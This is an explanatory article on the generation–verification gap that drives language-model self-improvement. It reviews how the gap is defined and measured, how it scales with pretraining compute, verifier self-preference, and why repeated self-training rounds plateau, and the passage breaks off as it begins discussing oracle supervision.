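# Mind the Gap: the generation–verification gap as the driver of self-improvement in language models

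## What the generation–verification gap is and how it is measured

A large language model generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. The same model can also judge whether a given answer to a question is right. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy gained by keeping only the answers that the model approves. If 50% of all its answers are right, but 60% of the approved ones are, the gap is 10 percentage points.

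Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the term this meaning. The six authors, from Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and Amazon, posted the paper in December 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They wanted to know what determines how much a model can gain by training on its own output. This matters to developers because human labels are expensive, and a developer whose model is already among the best has no stronger model to copy from. Earlier experiments had found that training a model on its own unfiltered output makes it worse.

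It isn't obvious that filtering should help either, since no new information enters if the model supplies both the answers and the judgements. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, make this point using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks. They argue that a model can nonetheless contain knowledge that is hard to extract. Computing the probability a model assigns to a given answer is easy, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently. So a model may assign the right answer the highest probability yet seldom produce it. Self-training then saves computation by making the model produce on an ordinary try an answer that once took many samples and a round of checking. This explains how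 a gain is possible but not how large it is, which Song and colleagues set out to measure.

### The self-improvement loop

The loop begins with the model acting as the generator and producing many answers to each question. Song and colleagues give the example of a question about how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at 12 dollars an hour, where three of five sampled answers reach the correct 10 dollars.

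The model then acts as verifier and judges each answer. In the illustration it approves three, two of which are right. The other treats 50 minutes as half an hour, adds an invented 2-dollar bonus and arrives at 8 dollars. The verifier also rejects a correct solution that works from the pay per minute. Despite these two mistakes, the share of correct answers rises from 60% before filtering to 66.7% after. Finally, the developer trains the model on the approved answers, which makes similar answers more likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

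Rejection sampling keeps only the answers whose score passes a threshold. Reinforcement learning instead treats the score as a reward and makes each answer more or less likely according to it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Song and colleagues name three conditions for a round to work:

- The answers to a question must vary in quality. A generator that always picks the likeliest next fragment gives the same answer every time and leaves the verifier nothing to choose between.
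- The verifier's scores must carry information about which answers are right.
- Training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully, so that the new model is about as accurate as the set it learned from.

The gap measures the verifier's contribution. It also depends on how much the generator's answers vary, since even a perfect verifier cannot improve the results on a question the generator always gets wrong.

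### The definitions

Let f be the generator and g the verifier. In self-improvement they are the same model, but g can be another one. Let u(x, y) be the true worth of answer y to question x, and let J(f) be the average of u over questions and over the answers f gives. In the mathematics tests, u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so J(f) is accuracy.

During self-improvement nobody supplies u, and the score û(x, y) from the verifier stands in for it. A function w turns scores into weights; under rejection sampling the weight is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. The reweighted generator, f[w(û)], multiplies the probability of each answer by its weight and then rescales the probabilities for that question so that they sum to one. The gap is accuracy after this step minus accuracy before:

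gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

Because the rescaling happens separately for each question, a verifier has to distinguish between good and bad answers to the same question, and gets no credit for recognising that a question is easy.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question and 50 are right. The verifier accepts 45 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Of the 75 it accepts, 45 are right, which is 60%, so the gap is 10 points. This is not a good verifier, since it lets through 60% of the wrong answers. It helps because it lets through a larger share, 90%, of the right ones. In general, if a is the generator's accuracy on a question, T the share of right answers the verifier accepts and F its false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts), then

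gap = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

The denominator is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, here 0.75. If the generator gives both right and wrong answers, the gap is positive exactly when T exceeds F. A verifier that accepts every answer has a gap of zero. One that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative gap, so filtering with it does harm.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and then averages over questions:

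relative gap = average over x of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

The 1 is the highest possible value of u. In the example, accuracy could rise by at most 50 points and filtering raises it by 10, so the relative gap is 20%. The relative gap is calculated for each question and then averaged. If filtering raises accuracy on a second question from 90% to 95%, the relative gap for that question is 50%, and the average over the two is 35%. Dividing the average gain by the average room for improvement would instead give 25%. Questions that the model nearly always gets right can therefore have a large effect on the average.

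The relative gap can also rise without the verifier getting any better at telling right from wrong. If the verifier in the example stays the same, with T at 90% and F at 60%, raising the generator's accuracy from 10% to 90% raises the relative gap from about 5% to about 31%. In practice, F probably rises too as the generator's errors get subtler, which would reduce the relative gap. This matters because Song and colleagues' best-known result, that the gap grows with the computing power spent on pretraining, concerns the relative gap and not the plain one.

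The link from the gap to actual improvement is a short inequality. Let fₜ be the model at the start of round t and fₜ₊₁ the model after training. If training brings the new model's accuracy within ε of the accuracy of the filtered answers, then

J(fₜ₊₁) − J(fₜ) ≥ gap(fₜ, g) − ε

The filtered answers are better than the old model's by exactly the gap, and the new model falls short of them by at most the training error, ε. With a gap of 10 points and a training error of 2 points, a model that started at 50% ends the round at 58% or better. The guarantee covers only one round, because the next has a new generator, verifier and gap. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds.

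### Why not just measure accuracy after training?

Song and colleagues distrust measuring self-improvement by training a model and testing it again, because its score can rise for reasons unrelated to better judgement. Many benchmarks mark an answer wrong if it isn't in the required format, and training on filtered answers also teaches the format. Changes in the length of answers can inflate scores too. In their preprint, *Mind the Gap* (2024), models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better after the first round of training than their starting accuracy plus the gap would predict. Song and colleagues traced the excess to formatting. They allow that training on easy problems might improve reasoning on hard ones, but saw no case of it.

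The gap avoids this problem because it compares two sets of answers from the same, unchanged model. It also takes much less compute to measure, since it needs no training run. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same quantity, which they call "verifier gain". It is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's accuracy. To test its predictions, they had generators answer repeatedly, up to ten times, until a verifier accepted an answer. Across 144 pairings of generator and verifier, the predicted gains tracked the actual ones, and more closely with ten attempts than with three. This is good evidence that the measure predicts how much filtering helps when a model is in use, but it doesn't test the training step, where ε applies.

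### How Song and colleagues measured it

A verifier needs a prompt and a way of turning its output into a score, and the choice affects the result. Song and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Multiple choice.** The model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it gives to "Correct" is the score.
- **Chain-of-thought binary.** The model writes out its reasoning about the answer and then gives a yes-or-no verdict.
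- **Chain-of-thought score.** The model reasons in the same way but ends with a mark from 1 to 10.
- **Tournament.** The model compares answers two at a time, and the winners go on to the next round. Repeated rounds can reduce a batch to a single answer.

The main tests used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Both have known answers, which made it possible to compute accuracy before and after filtering. For each question, the prompt included four worked examples. The model generated 128 answers with moderate randomness, then judged each answer once.

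*Mind the Gap* tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, which had been pretrained on text but not trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. This choice was meant to keep the effects of later training out of the measurements. When some experiments were repeated on instruction-trained models, the results were noisier. The models most people use have had that later training, so the findings may not carry over to them.

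Two features of the procedure affect the results, probably in opposite directions. By definition, û is the verifier's average score over many judgements, but the experiments use one judgement per answer, which is a noisy estimate of that average. This probably makes verifiers look weaker than they are. Mind the Gap acknowledges that several judgements per answer would be better and cites the cost of computing. The reported results also use the threshold that worked best for each verifier, which probably makes verifiers look more useful than they would be in practice. Finding that threshold requires the true answers, which a model improving on its own wouldn't have. The choice of threshold matters because marks on the 10-point scale pile up at 10.

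Gaps measured this way are often modest. When Qwen-2 72B scored its own GSM8K answers from 1 to 10, the gap was 2.28 points. With the multiple-choice method, it was 2.38 points.

### Other meanings of the term

Many researchers use "generation–verification gap" for the general idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In this sense, the gap is a property of the problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use it to explain why reinforcement learning often beats fitting a model directly to examples of preferred answers. On some problems, they argue, a good verifier is simpler than a good generator and so is easier to learn from the same data. Not every problem has this gap. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gives the example of solving climate change, where judging a proposal may require answers to economic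 questions that are just as hard. The same paper measured the "generator-discriminator gap", a forerunner of Song and colleagues' quantity, by having a model pick the better of two sampled answers and comparing the pick with an average sample.

Other papers measure the gap differently. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, credit Song and colleagues with the concept but measure it by uncertainty, comparing how improbable the model finds its ordinary answers with how improbable it finds the answers it selects for itself. This requires no answer key, but a confident mistake counts as a good answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare a model's ability to produce a fact, such as answering "What is the capital of France?", with its ability to verify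 one, such as judging whether Paris is the capital. They found that models learning new facts could often verify a fact while almost never producing it. The gap between the two abilities is then wide, but the gap as Song and colleagues define it would be near zero, because the model's samples would contain hardly any right answers to keep.

Readers are most likely to confuse this gap with the one in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), which cites Song and colleagues for the term but uses it to mean something close to the opposite. Its method, Weaver, combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers to choose one answer from a large sample. The paper defines the gap as pass@k (the share of questions with at least one right answer among k samples) minus the share for which the method selects a right answer. A large gap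 in this sense means that the verifier is missing right answers, and the paper aims to close it.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results show how much the two measures of the gap can differ. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answered 68.4% of questions correctly on the first try, and its pass@100 was 91.9%. Weaver selected a correct answer 87.7% of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure the gap as the shortfall from pass@100, which was 4.2 points. Song and colleagues measure something closer to the gain over the first try, which was 19.3 points. A baseline that relied on self-verification reached only 66.9%, so its gap was 25 points by the first measure and minus 1.5 by the second.

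## Whether the gap grows with pretraining compute

The relative gap tends to be larger in models pretrained with more compute. Song and colleagues found this on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, when each model reasoned about its own answers and scored them from 1 to 10. Within a family, models with more parameters generally take more compute to pretrain. The relative gap was 1.58%, 9.96%, 13.73% and 14.34% for the Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and 0.39%, 1.79% and 12.22% for the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. It also rose with model size in the Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5 families.

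If this holds generally, larger models should be able to remove a larger share of their own errors by filtering. Song and colleagues also conjecture that, with a good enough checking method, the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Each tenfold increase in compute would then add the same number of percentage points to the gap, though that number could differ between model families. A developer could then measure the gap in small models and predict it for a large one. When Song and colleagues reran the experiment on the Qwen-1.5 family with less and more random sampling, the upward trend held except for one model at the more random setting.

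### How regular is the trend?

The main GSM8K results cover 21 base models in six families, and only Qwen-1.5 has more than four sizes. Its relative gaps, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were −0.13%, 3.10%, 6.92%, 5.50%, 8.00%, 8.40% and 14.96%. The gap clearly rises overall, but it dips between 4 and 7 billion parameters, whereas *Mind the Gap* describes a steady rise. Raising the pass mark from 8 to 9 deepens the dip and makes the 7-billion model's gap slightly negative.

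The evidence that the relative gap grows linearly with log compute is weaker still. If parameter count is a rough guide to compute, the gap grew by about 5 points per doubling between the two smallest Qwen-2 models, but only about 0.2 points between the two largest. For Llama-2, growth sped up instead, from about 1.6 points per doubling to about 4.3. Linear growth couldn't continue indefinitely anyway, since the relative gap can't exceed 100%.

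The trend also depends on how the model checks its answers. Asking for reasoning and then a yes-or-no verdict gave a similar rise, but multiple-choice checking did not. At one threshold, multiple-choice checking lowered accuracy by 5.61 points for Qwen-1.5 14B and 1.98 points for the 32B model. Song and colleagues regard this method as unreliable and claim the trend only for certain methods. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because one can dismiss any method that shows no trend as unreliable. The multiple-choice figures also appear to use a different formula. They match the average gap divided by the average room for improvement, whereas the definition calculates the ratio for each question and then averages the results.

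The same tables weaken a related claim, that small models cannot improve themselves. *Mind the Gap* lists Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as having gaps of zero or less with nearly every method. This is true of Qwen-1.5 0.5B, but the other two had positive gaps in seven of the eight settings, though many were under one point.

### Does a larger relative gap mean better checking?

The plain gap, before dividing by the room for improvement, shows no clear trend. For Qwen-2, it was 0.64, 2.78, 1.97 and 2.08 points, from the smallest model to the largest (another table in the paper gives the last figure as 2.28). Between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank by a quarter, but the room for improvement shrank faster, from 51 points to 18, so the relative gap rose.

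Some of this rise is built into the arithmetic. As in the earlier example, the relative gap rises with the generator's accuracy, a, even if T and F, the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts, stay the same. The formula for a single question shows why:

relative gap = 1 − F / (aT + (1 − a)F)

A verifier that prefers right answers accepts more from a more accurate generator, so the denominator grows and the relative gap goes up.

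The effect of accuracy can be roughly removed. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by T/F, so dividing the odds after filtering by the odds before gives an estimate of T/F. A value of 1 means the filter leaves the odds unchanged. The estimates below are crude because they treat the whole benchmark as a single question, even though its questions vary widely in difficulty.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Estimated T/F |
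|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.64 | 1.58% | 1.03 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.78 | 9.96% | 1.12 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 1.97 | 13.73% | 1.12 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.08 | 14.34% | 1.16 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.25 | 0.39% | 1.02 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 0.97 | 1.79% | 1.06 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.44 | 12.22% | 1.15 |

By this estimate, larger models were somewhat better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. But Qwen-2 was no better at this with 7 billion parameters than with 1.5 billion, even though its relative gap rose by nearly four points.

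### Changing one model at a time

A larger model is a better verifier, but its own mistakes are probably also subtler, which makes them harder for it to catch. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by pairing generators and verifiers of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with larger verifiers when the generator was fixed, and shrank with stronger generators when the verifier was fixed.

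This is the best reply to the arithmetical objection. If the generator stays the same, so does its accuracy on every question, and a larger gap can only come from a verifier that is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So verification does improve with scale, at least in these two families. The experiment also suggests that the plain gap stays fairly flat when a model checks itself because larger models check better but also make subtler errors, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

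The finding about stronger generators is harder to interpret because a stronger generator leaves less room for improvement, so the gap can shrink even if its errors are no harder to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoided this problem by measuring how often verifiers rejected wrong answers. They tested 14 open models and GPT-4o in every pairing. When Qwen2.5-72B checked maths answers, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which left fewer signs of the error.

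Zhou and colleagues also found limits to what a larger verifier can do. As a verifier, GPT-4o had less of an advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B when the generator was strong, and when the problems were very easy or very hard. On hard maths problems, more capable verifiers levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.) This is partly because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. When a verifier rejected a right answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

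These results make it risky to extrapolate from older models. All else being equal, a larger verifier helps, but it helps less with a strong generator's answers, which are what a frontier model has to check when it trains on its own output.

### Combining ways of checking

A single method of checking may understate a model's ability to detect errors. Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed several methods at once. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods gave gaps of 2.08 to 2.51 points when used separately and 3.65 points when combined. For the 7B model, the best single method gave a gap of 4.66 points, and all three combined gave 5.46. The scores from different methods correlated only weakly, so one method could catch errors that another missed.

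Combining methods didn't always help. With Llama-3.1 8B, multiple-choice checking alone gained 4.34 points, while all three methods together gained 2.96. With Qwen-1.5 14B, the two reasoning-based methods together gained 2.45 points, but adding the harmful multiple-choice check turned that gain into a loss of 5.60 points.

A developer therefore needs to know which checks to trust. Saad-Falcon and colleagues faced the same problem when they combined 33 different models as verifiers. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, and weighting them by reliability beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Learning such weights usually takes many labelled answers, but their method, Weaver, estimates them mainly from how often the verifiers agree with one another.

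### Does the trend hold for models with later training?

The evidence that the relative gap grows with model size is weaker outside base models. Song and colleagues tested three families of models that had further training after pretraining. The relative gap rose with size only in Llama-2-Chat, which has just three sizes, and not in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct. The researchers had expected noisier results for these families, partly because the training of some recent models already includes a round of self-improvement.

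Lu and colleagues studied this more thoroughly, testing 37 base and post-trained models on nine benchmarks that ranged from competition maths and Sudoku to general knowledge. They compared the verifier gain when models checked themselves, others in the same family and models from other families. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves, and more accurate post-trained models gained no more from self-checking than less accurate ones. The gain from self-checking was close to zero for Qwen3 and for smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

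Gains were largest when models checked answers from a different model family. Some of that advantage may be unrelated to family, because the averages for a strong verifier include many weaker generators from other families, and these generators' errors are easier to catch.

The near-zero gains from self-checking seem to contradict the scaling result. Lu and colleagues reconcile the two by noting that Song and colleagues studied older models. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains from self-checking in the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. They suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while answering, which leaves little for a separate check to find. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

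This explanation is plausible, but a model can write "wait" without catching an error, and the four families differ in many other ways. Comparing the same Qwen models before and after reasoning training shows the training's effect more clearly. The training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking, but it made them better at checking answers from other families. Having less room for improvement could explain the smaller gain, but it wouldn't explain why the models accepted more of their wrong answers.

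The two papers also disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Verifier gain is a plain difference in accuracy, while Song and colleagues' scaling result is about the relative gap. They found no clear trend in the plain gap either. But a verifier gain near zero usually means a small relative gap too, unless the model is already close to perfect accuracy.

### Do models favour their own mistakes?

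A model that is biased towards its own answers will accept too many of its own errors. Lu and colleagues looked for a broader version of this bias by using numerical representations of the text to measure how similar two models' solutions were. Across 132 pairings of 12 models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose between models from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

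Other experiments compared how models judge their own answers with how they judge other models' answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, verifiers favoured their own answers, and did so more strongly when those answers were wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models prefer their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers are better. When they were wrong, though, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answers. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

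Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may arise because the question is too hard for it. A model that got a question wrong may fail to recognise the right answer, even when another model wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. With this control, about half of the earlier results they re-examined lost statistical significance.

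In one of their tests, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers for helpfulness, the bias that remained after the correction grew with model size. Before the correction, the average probability that a model would choose its own inferior answer fell from 49.8% for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 22.3% for the 32B model. After the correction, a model's excess preference for its own answer rose from about zero to 11.9 points. This result comes from one model family on one benchmark, but it fits the finding that stronger models accept more of their own errors.

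The cause matters when choosing a verifier. If a model favours its own work, another model of similar ability could verify that work better. If the question is too hard for the model, the developer needs a more capable verifier.

### More recent tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the original scaling experiment on newer base models. The closest recent test, in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), used instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and short fiction. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, judging quality, preferred these picks to unselected stories more than half the time. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more from picking than the 4-billion-parameter one, however many stories they had to choose from.

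Motwani and colleagues then trained models using comparisons made by a frozen copy of the original model as the reward. The trained version beat the original in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. This is consistent with the gap growing with scale, but two sizes are weak evidence about the gap itself. The training gains also depended on a hand-written list of criteria, introduced one at a time. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters won 76.4% of its comparisons.

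Qwen3 gained from judging its own stories, which is surprising because Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from it checking its own solutions. One possible reason is that choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether one answer is good enough. Another is that reasoning training teaches a model to catch errors in maths while it works, but does less to help it improve a story as it writes.

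Research on factual knowledge suggests that the gap may not keep growing. Davidson and colleagues found that models were at first better at verifying new facts than producing them, but this lead usually disappeared with more training as production caught up. They measured a different gap, and facts may be a special case. But if reasoning skills develop in the same way, the gap on a given kind of problem would grow with compute for a while and then shrink.

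## Why a model relying on its own judgement stops improving

A larger gap makes one round of self-improvement more productive, but it doesn't mean the model can keep improving over further rounds. Many researchers think that self-improvement only brings out abilities a model already has, and that it ends when the model's judgement can no longer improve its answers. On some tasks, the model has little ability to bring out even in the first round.

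### Tasks with little or no gap

Trivia is one example. Song and colleagues tested 21 base models on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. The models judged their own answers by the multiple-choice method, at two thresholds each. None of the 42 gaps reached one point, and 26 were negative. The lowest was −2.31 points, for Llama-2 13B. Filtering changed Qwen-2 72B's accuracy of 41.45% by 0.28 points at one threshold and −0.05 at the other. Song and colleagues argue that a model can answer a trivia question only if the fact appeared in its training data, and that otherwise it can't check an answer either.

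The evidence is limited because Song and colleagues used only multiple-choice checking on these questions, a method they distrust. But at one threshold, the same method produced gaps of 2.4 to 5.3 points for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, so it can identify right answers when a model is able to judge them.

Sudoku answers, by contrast, should be easy for a model to check. A completed 4×4 grid is valid if every row, column and 2×2 block contains the numbers 1 to 4, which takes only 12 simple checks. On 288 of these puzzles, filtering added 16.99 points to Qwen-2 72B's accuracy of 8.82%, nearly tripling it. But none of the 16 base models with fewer than 70 billion parameters gained as much as one point, and ten of them lost accuracy. Larger models didn't always gain either. Llama-3 70B lost 0.84 points, while Llama-3.1 70B, which is the same size and was about as accurate before filtering, gained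 5.5.

Sudoku is a standard example in complexity theory of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. The theory compares how the work required by the best possible procedures grows as the grids get larger. It doesn't apply to 4×4 grids, because only 288 valid completed grids exist and a program could solve any puzzle by trying them all. Even when a short checking procedure exists, a particular model may make mistakes carrying it out.

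Even a weak verifier can help. If 2% of a model's grids are right, a verifier twice as likely to accept a right grid as a wrong one would nearly double the accuracy. Qwen-2 7B started at 2.09% and lost 0.07 points, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking Sudoku, though they say they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

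### Recognising a fact before recalling it

The trivia result seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models learn to verify a fact before they can produce it. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to supply the missing answer and to judge whether candidate answers were correct. Judging improved first in all four model families. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

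The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answers, while in self-improvement the model has to produce them itself. The wrong candidates also differ. A model finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject than wrong answers from outside.

A model with little exposure to a fact can neither verify nor produce it. With more exposure, it learns first to verify the fact and later to produce it. Filtering helps only when some of the model's answers to a question are right and others are wrong. If a model gets most trivia questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, its generation–verification gap will be close to zero, even at an average accuracy of 41%.

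Davidson and colleagues found the same progression in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers as facts with high, medium and low coverage on the web. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it rejected its own wrong scores equally well, and had a 50% chance of getting each game right, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. They didn't test filtering, so it's unclear whether newer models could improve themselves on trivia. Asking the models to reason for longer made little difference to how well they answered questions or judged answers, which suggests that the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions weren't simply due to judging without reasoning.

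Their experiments also exposed a problem for any filter based on the model's own knowledge. When the researchers trained models on a new answer to a factual question, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

### What happens over repeated rounds

Models show a generation–verification gap on school maths problems, so self-improvement can at least start. Song and colleagues ran the self-improvement loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which reasoned about each answer and then gave a yes-or-no verdict. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, and larger models took about as many rounds as smaller ones. On the harder MATH problems, it took four rounds. With multiple-choice checking, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was near zero after one round.

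The definition of the gap suggests why improvement stops. Suppose the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and training reproduces the approved answers perfectly. After one round, the model gives only answers that the verifier approves. Filtering again removes nothing, so the gap is zero no matter how many of those answers are wrong.

In practice, self-improvement loops last longer because the model's verdicts on the same answer vary, training is inexact and the verifier changes along with the model. But when Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same answers 64 times, the larger models usually repeated their verdicts. When the gap is zero, the model may therefore still make mistakes, but it can't detect them.

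Song and colleagues also found that the answers became less diverse. Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The model became more likely to get a question right on a single try, but there were more questions it never got right, even in many tries.

Training can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 tries is right. Suppose training raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 95% on one question and lowers it from 5% to 0.1% on another. Average accuracy rises from 32.5% to about 48%, but average pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to about 55%. The drop comes from the second question, where 100 tries would almost always have included a right answer before training but seldom do afterward.

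To find out why diversity fell, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with verifiers that stayed the same throughout. When they used true labels to choose which of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to keep, diversity didn't fall. When they used Qwen-1.5 72B instead, it fell much as before. Filtering with true labels removes every wrong answer, but even a strong verifier accepts some, and training then makes those answers more common.

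The verifier's errors compound over repeated rounds of training. If it accepts a certain wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one 80% of the time, the wrong answer becomes more than twice as common relative to the right one after five rounds of rejection sampling. A better verifier makes fewer such errors, but repeated training still amplifies the ones that remain.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this kind of training "sharpening", because it concentrates probability on the answers that the model already rates highly. In the version they analyse, the rating is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. The model samples several answers to each question, keeps the most probable one and trains on it.

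Sharpening ends when the model nearly always gives the original model's most probable answer. Once that answer has more than half the probability, the model can find it without sampling, by choosing the most likely next token at each step. The theory doesn't guarantee that this answer is right, and if it's wrong, sharpening makes the model give it more often.

Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks to see whether probability is a useful guide, selecting the most probable of 50 sampled answers. This was often more accurate than choosing the most likely token at each step, and training on the selected answers also improved accuracy in the cases they tried.

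Some knowledge may be too deeply buried to extract this way. Let π(y*|x) be the probability that the original model gives its most probable answer, y*, to question x. The difficulty of sharpening depends on the coverage coefficient:

C = average over x of 1 / π(y*|x)

If the model gives the answer it rates highest once in 100 tries on every question, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can avoid this growth, but only under further assumptions about the model.

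### The solver–verifier model

Sharpening describes where the loop ends, while Sun and colleagues try to describe how it gets there. Their two measures of uncertainty, Uₛ for ordinary answers and Uᵥ for the ones the model selects for itself, are average negative log-probabilities, so a lower number means a more confident model. To select an answer, the model discards those of 16 samples that it scores poorly and takes the most probable of the rest, adjusting for length. The gap is G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, and the model of training is

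dUₛ/dt = −αE,  dUᵥ/dt = −βE,  E ≈ kG − b

Here t is the number of passes through the training questions. E is a driving force, by analogy with potential energy in physics, and grows with the gap. The constants α and β set how fast each uncertainty falls, and α is the larger, so the gap shrinks. Solving the equations gives an exponential decay:

G(t) = (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α−β)t) + b/k

The uncertainty of ordinary answers then levels off at

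Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − [α/(α − β)] × (G₀ − b/k)

For example, let Uₛ start at 10 and Uᵥ at 6, with α = 3, β = 1 and b/k = 1. The gap shrinks from 4 to 1, with Uₛ levelling off at 5.5 and Uᵥ at 4.5. The model ends up more confident in its ordinary answers than it was in its selected answers at the start, because the selected answers improve too. For a given Uₛ(0), a larger initial gap means a lower final uncertainty.

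Sun and colleagues tested this on four small models from the Phi and Llama families. Over ten passes through GSM8K and MATH, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. That is a weak test, since many curves that fall and then flatten would fit about as well. Predicting the final level from the first few passes would be more convincing.

A bigger problem is that a model can grow more confident while becoming less accurate. Confidence and accuracy usually rose together, sometimes by a lot. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the MATH training questions, for example, rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. But when Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini judged their MATH answers true or false, their confidence kept rising after their accuracy had begun to fall. Sun and colleagues suggest that wrong answers misled the models, which is also the most likely reason for the loss of diversity in Song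 and colleagues' experiments. The equations therefore predict a limit to a model's confidence, but its accuracy may peak before it reaches that limit.

Sun and colleagues also compared three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. The version that had already been through reinforcement learning improved most slowly. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that recent reasoning models gain little from checking themselves.

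### How close can a model get to training on true answers?

A self-improvement loop can level off because the model has reached the limit of its ability or because its judgement is poor. Comparing training on the model's own judgements with training on the true answers, known as oracle supervision, helps to separate the two. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, mostly at Google, 2026) makes this comparison using Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out who is which. The researchers trained models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

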